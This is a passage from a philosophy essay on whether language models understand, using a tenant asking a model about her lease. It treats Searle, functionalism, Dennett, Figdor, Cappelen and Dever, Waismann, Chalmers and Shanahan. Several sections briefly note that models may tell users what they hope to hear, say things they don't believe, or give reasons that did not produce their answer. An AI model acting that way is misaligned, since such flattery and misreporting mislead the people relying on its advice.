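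If this is right, a model that couldn't have conscious thoughts couldn't have beliefs about the lease. But the argument is about beliefs and desires, so it covers understanding only if understanding a sentence works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle's 1980 argument doesn't directly support his later move from understanding to consciousness, and that people who reject the link can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Havlík reports that Anders Søgaard rejects the link because he thinks people can understand language unconsciously. Searle would say that such understanding counts as mental only because it could become conscious.

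He also expresses some uncertainty about machines in this book. He thinks we can tell that dogs are conscious because they have eyes, ears and noses much like ours, and similar causes have similar effects. But he says this method gives only sufficient conditions for ascribing mental states, not necessary ones. He was "quite confident" that the computer he used every day was unconscious, but admitted that he couldn't prove it. The Chinese room argument therefore can't establish the claim that a computer's understanding is "zero".

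### The room with a language model in it

Durt objects that Searle's Chinese room assumes that mechanical rules could produce a whole conversation, which nobody had shown. He thinks a book of such rules belongs in a fairy tale, like a talking teapot. Language models make the book look less fanciful, because a network's numbers and the instructions for using them are a kind of rule book. Defenders of Searle's view can now use these models to make the thought experiment more plausible.

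Suppose a clerk who can't read English has a warehouse full of binders containing the numbers that make up the tenant's model. A messenger brings him her lease and her question as a long row of code numbers, one for each piece of text. He multiplies and adds as his instructions direct, picks the next code, writes it at the end of the row and repeats the process. This would take many lifetimes. When he has finished, someone outside turns the codes back into text saying that she must give written notice by the end of April, but the clerk has no idea that there is a lease.

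The defender can add that it makes no difference to the clerk whether a programmer chose the numbers or training produced them, whether some of the codes came from a photograph of the lease, or whether others cause a machine to email the letting agent. Searle imagined a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, and replied that the man inside would only be receiving and sending more symbols. On this view, the loose resemblance between networks and brains doesn't show that networks understand either. Searle considered a program that copied every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined the man running it by turning taps on a set of water pipes.

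Havlík thinks that neural networks have refuted Searle empirically. They run as programs on ordinary computers, yet they recognise images and produce texts in ways that Searle had tied to the biology of the brain. This counts against some of what Searle said about the brain's special abilities, but it doesn't affect his Chinese room argument, which assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers. Havlík also argues that even a machine that only shuffles symbols must identify each symbol, and that this already involves a minimal kind of meaning. But a coin-sorting machine identifies coins by size and weight, and we don't think it understands what they are worth.

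Some recent critics of language models make a weaker claim than Searle's. According to Havlík, Browning and LeCun compare the models to students who imitate their professors' jargon without really knowing what they are talking about. Such students understand a little, and we can find out how little by asking them more questions. A critic who says that a model's understanding is shallow therefore has to reconsider when the model gives better answers, while Searle doesn't, because his argument never relied on bad answers.

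The clerk example is still open to the systems reply. A data centre has chips instead of a clerk, and someone who says that the model understands the lease isn't claiming that the chips do. Searle's defender then has to appeal to what causes understanding. Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like us, we would find it irresistible to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should change our minds once we learn that a formal program explains its behaviour. But we don't change our minds about people when we learn that nerve cells explain their behaviour. He would say that nerve cells produce understanding and programs don't. We have good evidence that nerve cells do, but the clerk example shows at most that the clerk himself needn't understand. Whether a running model understands would depend on which features of nerve cells produce understanding.

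## The view that machines understand in the direct sense

If understanding comes from the way nerve cells' signalling is organised, rather than from the cells' chemistry, a machine with the same organisation would understand just as people do. We wouldn't need a derivative sense of "understanding" to describe it.

This view is primarily about what "understands" means when we say it of machines. Someone who denies that the tenant's model understands the clause often means that it lacks exactly what the tenant has, and so also uses the word in its direct sense. To show that the model understands, a defender of the view has to say what the model shares with the tenant, or explain how we can know that it understands without identifying what they share.

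### The same role in different materials

Functionalists think a state counts as understanding because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it combines with other states. Water clocks, pendulum clocks and quartz clocks are made of different materials, yet each is a clock in the direct sense because it keeps time. The tenant's understanding of the clause comes from reading it. It leads her to say that June is too early when combined with her flatmate's dates, and to write to the landlord in April when combined with her own wish to leave. On this view, if some state of the model has the same role, the model understands the clause too. Cases of understanding have the role in common, so it doesn't matter that Wittgenstein found no single experience of understanding.

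Many researchers who study animal minds make a similar assumption. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls it the cognition thesis, which is that systems with very different structures can have cognition if their parts are arranged appropriately. The thesis leaves open which arrangements are appropriate. Researchers looked for cognition first in animals such as primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds, which have no nerve cells.

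A functionalist therefore has to decide how much the role includes beyond giving sensible answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores every possible conversation and replies by looking up a match. Its answers would be sensible, but few people would say that it understood them. The example suggests that the role must include something about what happens between the question and the answer. Nobody could build Blockhead, because even with conversations of only 100 words and 1,000 choices for each word, it would have to store 10^300 conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not Blockheads. The models store some of their training text word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they can produce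 text that never appeared in training.

If the role includes too much, only people can fill it. The tenant's understanding also makes her worry about paying rent for a flat she has left, and it changes how she reads the agent's next letter. If these connections are essential, a model fills only part of the role. At the lenient end, Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a machine needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. He infers that conscious, intelligent machines are closer than most people realise. Functionalism alone doesn't settle whether he is right, because functionalists can disagree about how many connections the role includes.

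We would draw up any such list by studying people, but that need not make the machine's understanding derivative. Someone could likewise work out what a clock does by studying pendulum clocks. Once he can describe keeping time without mentioning pendulums, he doesn't need a derivative sense of "clock" for quartz clocks.

Filling the functional role might still not be enough for understanding. Block also imagined the people of China exchanging radio signals in the pattern of a brain's nerve cells, and doubted that the nation would have a mind. Functionalists can give the systems reply, as Searle's critics did about the Chinese room. Neither side has an independent way to check whether the nation understands.

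### Thermostats and the intentional stance

Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by attributing them. John McCarthy argued in 1979 that we can attribute beliefs even to a thermostat. He gave it three beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. He admitted that we can explain a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, but he thought a theory of belief should cover the simplest cases, just as arithmetic includes zero and one.

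Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of the view. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act sensibly on those beliefs and wants. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense.

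Dennett replied to the objection that a stance's success is only a fact about us by arguing that the success reveals a real pattern, which would be there even if nobody used the stance. For example, the tenant could type the start date of her lease in figures, write it out in words or upload a photograph. The calculations in the network would differ each time, but the model's answer would probably still be that she must give notice by the end of April. Someone who followed every calculation but had no notion of belief would miss what these cases have in common.

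This view may attribute understanding to too many things, as Searle argued with his example of a falling stone. Dennett excluded cases like a lectern that wants to stay where it is, because attributing that desire to it doesn't improve our predictions. The thermostat is harder to exclude. Dennett imagined gradually improving one, for instance by enabling it to detect whether people are shivering and order its own fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its states fit its behavior, but he saw no sharp point at which it would start to have real beliefs.

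If understanding also comes in degrees of this kind, the thermostat and the tenant could be at opposite ends of one scale, and the word could have the same sense for both. But then we would learn very little from being told only that a model understands, because the model could be anywhere on that scale. We would want to know how many kinds of question and changes in circumstances the model can handle.

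Blockhead raises a different problem for interpretivists, since it would behave exactly like someone who understands. They can accept that it would understand, but add that nobody will ever encounter such a system. Or they can say that beliefs are no longer the best explanation of its replies once we know about the stored conversations. The second reply makes understanding depend partly on what is inside the system, which makes interpretivism more like functionalism.

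### Beliefs and desires in a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, considering both interpretivism and theories that require particular inner states. They argue, largely from experiments on the models' internal workings, that models do represent the world. For an interpretivist, however, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A model could therefore represent the tenant's dates and still have no beliefs about them, if its behaviour were too disorganised to count as pursuing any goal.

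Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the doubt that a model that only produces text does enough to have beliefs and desires. They reply that a person whose whole life took place through text could still have both. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after it had played the second role. Newer agents that write software split a job into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a particular file and wants the tests to pass.

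Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user's instructions set the agent's goals. Each session starts afresh, so no stable set of beliefs builds up, although many services now carry notes from earlier conversations into new ones. Training may also have left the model with a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of goals. The first complication is the least troubling, because an employee also takes many of her goals from someone else's instructions and still has beliefs about how to carry them out.

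They think instability may be the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write a good poem. Or the model may have a single goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

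Both replies have drawbacks. If even a small change of wording produced a new agent, we couldn't use what we learned about one agent to predict the next, and interpretivists attribute beliefs in order to predict behavior. If models give the answers that please people, we can't infer their beliefs from their answers. Because the tenant seems to hope she can leave in June, her model might answer that she can. She could check by telling it that she would like to stay, or by changing the dates so that the answer she hopes for is wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, but think the case is much stronger than for a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that may meet some of their conditions to a small degree.

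### Fruit flies that decide

Biologists write that neurons prefer, that plants and fruit flies decide, and that bacteria communicate linguistically. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (2014), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we should read such reports literally by default. Her 2018 book, *Pieces of Mind*, defends this view under the name "Literalism", which is a view about what the words refer to. According to a review of the book, Literalism allows that neurons may not predict anything, but holds that "predict" refers to the same kind of action whether we say it of a child, a dog, a pea plant or a neuron.

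In *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about her book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor divides the evidence for extending a word into two kinds. A *qualitative* analogy relies on similarities in structure or behaviour, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. A *quantitative* analogy applies the same mathematical model to both cases. According to another review of the book, she thinks the second kind is better because it challenges the assumption that the human case sets the standard for the word.

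One of her examples is the drift-diffusion model of decisions, which psychologists use for tasks such as judging whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence, x, which changes as follows:

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, which is larger when the evidence is clearer, dt is a short interval, and s dW is random noise of size s. The person chooses "right" when x reaches a threshold +a and "left" when it reaches −a. If x starts at zero and "right" is correct, the chance of a correct choice is 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²)). If v and s are both 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the share of correct choices from 88% to 98%, but the average decision takes about two and a half times as long. The model thus captures how people become more accurate by taking longer, and slower and less accurate as the task gets harder.

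Fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of a smell also take longer and make more mistakes when the concentrations are close, and the same model fits their choices. Figdor's other example is a model of learning based on *prediction error*, which is the reward received plus the value now expected from the future, minus the value expected a moment earlier. The model fits the firing of certain neurons, which respond at first to an unexpected reward and later to the signal that precedes it. Figdor thinks that if psychologists call the first model an account of deciding when it fits people, we should say the same when it fits flies.

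But a shared equation may not be enough to support this. The drift-diffusion equation also describes a grain of pollen carried along a narrow tube, jostled by water molecules, until it reaches one end or the other, and nobody thinks the grain decides. Figdor could reply that x stands for evidence in the fly and for position in the tube. That difference is real, but it comes from how we interpret x, since the equation is the same in both cases. Someone who doubts that flies decide will also doubt that anything in them is evidence *for* a choice, at least in the way the tenant has evidence about her lease.

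Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that Figdor relies on a controversial reading of what scientific models show. She adds that even if people and other things had the same psychological properties, this wouldn't justify Figdor's claim that our psychological words are undergoing radical conceptual change. A discovery about properties need not change what words mean. For instance, biologists could discover that two animals belong to one species while everyone kept using two names with different meanings.

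Figdor's argument also helps less with "understands" than with "decides", because we have no generally accepted equation for understanding a clause that we could fit first to people and then to language models. A defender can still rely on her more general point in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that we may learn about minds from the human case without making it the standard for every other case. As she notes, we already accept this for perception. We learn what seeing is from people, but a bee that sees ultraviolet light isn't seeing in a derivative sense.

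### Nonsense, metaphor or a technical sense

There are other ways to read the biologists' reports. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker draw on Wittgenstein's remark about living human beings and what behaves like them. They hold that it makes no sense to say that a brain decides, since only the whole animal can. Figdor thinks this relies too much on past usage. *1. The Problem* reports her earlier argument that words for activities extend to new domains more readily than words for objects. Engineers, for example, can build a new kind of walker without giving it flesh-and-bone legs, and they don't first need a new sense of "walk".

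The way researchers use psychological terms is hard to explain if the terms are metaphors. Figdor observes that researchers use them persistently and selectively to report their findings. They say that neurons predict but not that neurons daydream, and they run experiments to find out whether a prediction occurred. Persistence alone proves little, because scientists can keep using a metaphor for years. But if "predict" were only a colourful way of describing the data, researchers would probably have a plainer description and use it when precision mattered.

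In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor calls a third reading the strongest rival to her own. On this reading, "decides" is literally true of flies but refers to something different from what people do, much as "work" in physics differs from work in an office. She answers that its defenders need a principled way to distinguish the two, without assuming that only people really decide. One could say that people, unlike flies, can give reasons for their decisions, but Figdor can reply that people often decide without being able to say why. This criterion also wouldn't obviously exclude a language model, which will give the tenant reasons for its answer if she asks, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

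### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what they consider plain observations about ChatGPT rather than looking for a shared property. When someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells her that the capital is Paris. It also makes suggestions, and it corrects its mistakes when users point them out.

They then argue that one mental feature brings others with it. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about that topic, and so has beliefs about it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. It takes reasoning to choose actions that serve goals and answers that fit questions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", though it needn't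 resemble us in every way. They deliberately leave out consciousness.

Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of understanding. They don't claim that it *constitutes* understanding, as a crude functionalist would. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the fact that he could conceivably be innocent doesn't undermine that conclusion. They think that Searle's room and Block's nation likewise show only that our evidence could mislead us, which we already knew. A sceptic must identify a feature that people have and the room or the nation lacks, show that nothing can understand without it, and then show that language models lack it too.

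They also don't think we need a theory of understanding first. Biologists found frogs long before they knew anything about genes, and they still dispute what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We can see that a robot walks, and then conclude that walking doesn't require muscles. On this approach, we collect cases of understanding first and then look for what they have in common, as chemists did with gold.

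### How far the observations go

The second step of the argument can run in either direction. If answering requires goals, someone convinced that language models have none will conclude that they don't answer questions. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this possibility, and spend much of the book on features that models supposedly lack. They are less patient with someone who accepts that a model answers questions but denies that it knows anything. We set exams because right answers show what students know, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat models differently. But a pocket calculator also gives right answers, and few people would say that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator only displays results and doesn't answer questions. The argument would then depend mostly on the first step, which must already distinguish a real answer from a correct output.

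A sceptic will object that this assumes what the argument was supposed to show. Cappelen and Dever see the danger, and compare it to arguing that there is a monster in Loch Ness by citing sightings of it. A doubter would accept at most that people had *reported* sightings. Cappelen and Dever therefore offer a second argument, from people's judgements. People are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, perhaps right well over 99% of the time, and many people judge that language models understand and answer them. These judgements are strong evidence that the models do, so we should believe it unless something counts against it.

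They base the figure on everyday life, in which people hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for something with a mind, or a neighbour for something without one. But a cashier who has handled only genuine banknotes and bus tickets could be equally good at telling them apart and still accept a forgery. Unlike refrigerators, language models are trained on the words by which we recognise understanding, and then on people's approval of their replies. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with earlier critics that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions. The judgements may still be true, but this makes people's reliability in other cases weaker evidence for them.

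Cappelen and Dever reply that people soon see through a poor imitation. ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, briefly fooled some people, but people have now talked to language models for far longer and still have the impression of talking to a mind. They also point out that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures quite unlike us, so we aren't simply recognising human bodies. These are reasonable points against the idea that a few minutes of fluent text have misled everyone, but longer conversations wouldn't expose an imitation that was good enough.

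Tests designed to detect understanding can give better evidence of it than casual conversation. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance from competence. A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions, or because a superficial pattern matches the right answers, and then fail when an irrelevant detail changes. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as a tired student can. So the tenant's model should get the flatmate's dates right even if the lease has an unusual layout and the clause uses unfamiliar wording. If it did, we would have better grounds for saying that it understood, though Searle would still not be satisfied.

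Millière and Buckner also reject a quick argument against machine understanding: developers first trained the model to predict the next piece of text, so that is all it does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever object similarly to the claim that a model is "just" autocomplete. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

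### Loose talk, pretence and the healthy diet

The argument from people's judgements fails if they don't mean what they say. Cappelen and Dever note that someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back when a friend asks whether refrigerators can really be angry. But someone who says ChatGPT told her the way from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and describe the directions. People who say loosely that dinner will be ready in an hour can also say "roughly an hour", but it would be odd to say that a chatbot "roughly answered" and mean that it did something a bit like answering. If "the chatbot answered" were loose talk, it would also be hard to see what the strictly true statement behind it was.

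Others suggest that users are playing make-believe with the chatbot's text as a prop. But users don't control the answers, which is also how the model differs from a doll. Cappelen and Dever add that people never seem to stop playing, and that they would presumably know if they were pretending.

The exchanges are invented, so they illustrate how people might talk but don't show how often people talk that way. Even if people do talk this way, it doesn't follow that the sense is direct. Suppose the tenant says that her new diet is healthy, and her friend asks whether a diet can really be healthy. She will stand by what she said and explain what the diet has done for her blood pressure. She isn't speaking loosely or pretending, but "healthy" is still derivative when applied to a diet.

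Another of their examples is stronger evidence against a derivative sense. We can say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", where "so did" has the same meaning as "answered". By contrast, "Simon is healthy, and so is his diet" sounds like a joke, because a diet is healthy only in a derivative sense.

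## The view that usage must be decided or a new word coined

Most of the arguments so far assume that the meaning of "understands" already determines whether the tenant's model understands her lease, even if the answer is hard to work out. Some philosophers think instead that past use of such words doesn't settle what to say about machines, so we must either decide how to use the old word or coin a new one.

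### Giant cats and three kinds of mother

In 1945, the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our empirical concepts have an *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) says that a word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagines that we check that there is a cat in the next room by looking at it, stroking it and making it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could say that it is a cat with extraordinary properties or that it belongs to a new species, and what we learned when we learned the word "cat" doesn't determine which we should say.

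Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people's use of it fluctuates. We could remove that vagueness by agreeing on a boundary, just as we could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture this way, because we don't know in advance which cases will raise new doubts about whether a word applies.

Shapiro and Roberts add that open texture can become evident when something speakers took for granted stops being true. They take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. People used to assume that the woman who produced the egg also gave birth. Now one woman can provide the egg, a second can carry the pregnancy and a third can raise the child, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother.

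People may have made a similar assumption about "understands". Until a few years ago, only human beings could explain a clause and apply it to new dates, and they were also conscious, needed somewhere to live and had to answer for their carelessness. The model can explain and apply the clause, but it is at least doubtful whether it shares any of these other characteristics.

This doesn't prove that the word is open in the model's case. Many philosophers make an exception for words like "gold", whose boundaries they leave to scientists, and "understands" may be such a word. (Waismann himself used "gold" as an example, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.) *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Searle, for instance,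 could say that there is already a fact about whether the model understands, and that we just can't check it yet. Our uncertainty about what to say fits his view as well as Waismann's.

Shapiro and Roberts describe several options for speakers if the word *is* open here. They can decide whether it covers the new cases. They can let it acquire several related senses, only some of which cover the new cases. Or they can coin new terms, such as "gestational mother".

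### Thinking robots and swimming submarines

Alan Turing expected speakers to settle the matter without anyone calling for a decision. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he thought it absurd to find out whether machines can think by polling people about their use of the words. But he predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting an objection. He was too optimistic about the date, and people who speak this way may still meet objections today.

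His prediction combines a change in usage with a change in opinion, which could happen separately. The philosopher David Chalmers recalls in *Verbal Disputes* that Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish. Ishmael knows that whales have lungs and warm blood, so his disagreement with the biologist Linnaeus may be only about the word "fish". If English speakers had followed Ishmael, "whales are fish" would now be true, but nobody would have learned anything about whales. Similarly, if everyone starts to say that models understand, people may have discovered something about models, or the word may only have spread.

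In *Robots*, Hilary Putnam (1964) imagines a community of robots who speak English and know as little about their own insides as the ancient Greeks knew about the nervous system. When a robot sees something red, a switch inside it called flip-flop 72 comes on, and the robot says that something looks red. After robot scientists discover the switch, robot philosophers argue about whether seeming to see red *is* having flip-flop 72 on, just as human philosophers argue about brain states.

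Putnam puts psychological words in quotation marks when he applies them to robots. A robot "knows" something when it is in a state that plays the role in its behaviour that knowing plays in ours. He says that whether this is the same sense of the word or "only analogous" depends on whether the robot is conscious. He concludes that we must decide whether robots are conscious, because no discovery would answer the question. He would decide in the robots' favour, since he thinks discriminating by how hard or soft a body is is as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

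Noam Chomsky also thinks there is a decision to make, but that much less depends on it. He has compared asking whether machines think with asking whether submarines swim, a comparison the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made in 1984. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Engineering research couldn't settle whether submarines swim, because the answer depends only on how far English speakers have chosen to extend the word.

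The comparison works because people who disagree about whether submarines swim agree about how submarines move. But those who disagree about whether a model understands may also disagree about more than the word, and deciding how to use it would then settle only part of their dispute.

### Banning the word

Chalmers has a method for finding out whether anything would be left. He counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. In his model case, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, so that the two always face each other. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once people see this, they have nothing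 left to argue about.

The method is to ban the disputed word and its synonyms, then ask the parties to state something they still disagree about. This remaining disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that settling it either way would settle the original too. If they can find such a disagreement, and it isn't itself verbal, their dispute was about more than a word.

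Suppose a tenant says that an AI model understood a clause in her lease, and her friend says it didn't. To find out whether they disagree about anything besides the word, we can ask them to continue without saying "understand", "grasp" or "comprehend". He may then say that the model would have got the date wrong if the landlord's solicitor had worded the clause differently, and she may say that it wouldn't. They can test this in ten minutes. But he may instead agree with her about every answer the model would give, and agree that it isn't conscious and has no stake in the matter, and still refuse to say that it understood. Their dispute is then only about the word, like the one in William James's example about whether a man circling a tree goes round the squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk.

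Banning the word "understanding" doesn't settle the dispute between Searle and the functionalists. They could agree about every answer the model would give and still disagree about whether a machine organised like a brain would be conscious, or whether anything in the running model is *about* the flat. If we suspect that "about" is also causing trouble, we can ban it too and start again.

Chalmers argues that whether a question is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. So Chomsky's comparison is right for only some disputes about machines.

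Sometimes the ban leaves people unable to express a real disagreement. Someone whose only moral word was "good" couldn't explain a moral disagreement if we banned that word. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and thinks that in English it happens only with words for especially primitive concepts. A critic could claim that "understands" is one of these words, and that no others describe what the model lacks. But Searle had other words for what he lacked in Chinese. He could say that the symbols weren't about anything for him, and he later appealed to consciousness. A critic who can't offer even this much has to give some reason to think he disagrees about more than the word.

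Even a purely verbal dispute can matter. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where people's rights may depend on what a word covers. Suppose the tenant's insurance pays for losses caused by bad advice, provided that the adviser "understood the policyholder's lease". If the model gets the date wrong and she has to pay an extra month's rent, her claim may depend on whether "understood" covers language models. The court has to decide the claim even though she and the insurer agree about the facts.

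### What the tenant might infer

A decision about the word would matter to the tenant mainly because of what she might infer from "it understood the clause": that the model will handle a reworded version, that she can rely on it, that it is to blame if the date is wrong, or that it has interests of its own. We can ask which of these inferences would still hold if the word had a derivative sense. Suppose "the model understands the clause" means only that it answers questions about the clause as someone who understood it would. This sense is derivative because we explain it by referring to people who understand.

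The inference about rewording still holds. Someone who understood the clause could handle different wording, so a model that can't doesn't understand the clause even in this sense. The earlier step, from the model's one right answer to the claim that it understood, becomes weaker. When a friend gives the right date, we expect him to handle a reworded clause because we know how such abilities go together in people, but we have to check whether a model can handle one.

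Reliance partly remains, but even with a person, understanding isn't enough to justify it. A letting agent may understand the clause and still mislead the tenant because he works for the landlord. The tenant needs an adviser who also tells her the truth and warns her when he isn't sure. A model that tends to give people the answers they hope for could fail to do so, however well it understood the clause.

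The implication of blame doesn't carry over to AI systems, but it didn't strictly follow in the human case either, as the ten-year-old with her mother's lease showed. The same is true of interests. We know that the friend has interests because he is a human being, and we would know it even if he had never understood a clause. Putnam makes a similar point in reply to the philosopher Kurt Baier. He grants that "that robot has the 'sensation' of red" has implications that are missing when we talk about each other, but says this is because we think of the robots as robots.

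The tenant may be using "understood" in its ordinary sense and declining to blame the model because of what else she knows about models. So declining to blame it doesn't show that she is using the word in a second sense.

Another inference does depend on which sense of "understand" is meant. If the tenant and her friend both understand the clause, she can guess what sort of mistakes he will make. He might misread a date when he is tired, but he won't suddenly treat the landlord as the tenant. If the model understood in the direct sense, because the same kind of thing was going on in it as in her friend, she could expect its mistakes to resemble his. If it understands only in the derivative sense, she knows what its answers are like when they are good, but not how they will go wrong.

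### Using the old words with care

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) worried about such inferences. He thought that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" lead people to see these systems as more human than they are, and he advised repeatedly stepping back to remember how the systems work. The paper, revised in 2023, also says that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because it only predicts sequences. Some readers took him to mean that such systems are only predictors and can't have beliefs.

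Shanahan replied in 2024 that his claim was about words, not about what models are. He says "language models do not literally have beliefs" is his shorthand for saying that it isn't always appropriate to speak of belief when a model says something, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing.

Shanahan thinks that "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system does more. The lowest level is the bare network, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Next comes a program that uses the network to hold a conversation, then systems that also take in images, then systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world. He says we ordinarily use "belief" in situations where someone finds something out and acts differently as a result. For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full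 can go and look, but a program that only converses can't.

The tenant's model may be some way up this scale, since it might read a photograph of her lease and email the agent. We may also ordinarily use "understands" in slightly different situations from "believes". You have to look in the pot to find out whether it is full, but you show that you understand a clause mostly by talking about it, and a program that only converses can do much of that.

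One difficulty is that a remark can be inappropriate because it is false or because it is misleading. If a tenant who has read all of her lease tells her brother that she has read *some* of it, her remark is true but suggests that she has not read the rest. Saying that a model believes something might also be true but misleading. If so, the model does believe it, and we need only add a caveat. Shanahan would probably decline to say which kind of fault he has in mind, because he dislikes questions about what something really is. But advice on when to say that a model believes something does not settle whether it does.

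van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, are more relaxed about the old words. They ask when it is reasonable to attribute understanding to a model, and answer that it depends on whether doing so helps us. Like Dennett, they value talk of mental states because it lets us predict behaviour without knowing the machinery behind it. Talk of what a model "knows" or "confuses" can also help people to make requests and explain errors. It would be no help in landing a rover on Mars, where engineers do better with physics.

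Different groups can therefore reasonably make different decisions about the word. Scientists may refuse to attribute mental states to models because this fits badly with other theories, such as those that connect mental states with patterns of brain activity. If the tenant keeps the word and the neuroscientist refuses it, "understands" might end up with several senses, one of the outcomes that Shapiro and Roberts describe.

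However, van Dijk and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't deny a model "real" understanding, because mental states are in principle inaccessible from outside, in people as well as machines. This goes too far. Nobody in 1900 could see an atom, but there was good indirect evidence about atoms, and it would have been false to claim that an object lacked them. If understanding has a hidden cause, we might get indirect evidence of that too.

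### Quasi-belief

Chalmers prefers a new word. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, quoted at length in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), introduces the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour, by some appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it. He defines quasi-desire in the same way. Interpretivists give this account of belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, so he doesn't have to defend their theory.

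We can use this word to explain what the model does. It quasi-believes that notice is due by the end of April and quasi-desires to give a helpful answer, so it tells the tenant to write by then. This leaves open whether the model also has real beliefs. In Bay Area Science's announcement of a May 2026 lecture, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says the models we talk to are "at least" quasi-agents.

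We can define "quasi-understands" in the same way. The tenant also behaves as someone who understands the clause would, so she quasi-understands it too. The new word therefore applies to her and the model in the same sense, although nobody could learn it without already knowing what understanding is. Putnam's quotation marks had a similar purpose, but he used them only for the robots. "Quasi" is easily heard as "not really", and anyone who says that a model has *merely* quasi-beliefs adds a claim that is not in Chalmers's definition.

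### Whether "quasi" postpones the question

Chalmers admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that this puts language models in the same class as things that are nothing like them. He says the old scripted chatbot ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. He thinks we will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, and that the new word just delays this.

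One can reply that the word is meant to put the question off. A programmer may need to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Windows or for Linux, and she shouldn't have to settle the philosophy of mind first. We can still distinguish models from ELIZA by asking how many quasi-beliefs a system has and how much they let us predict. If the tenant told ELIZA that her lease began in February, it would turn her words into another question, and nothing it said later would depend on the date.

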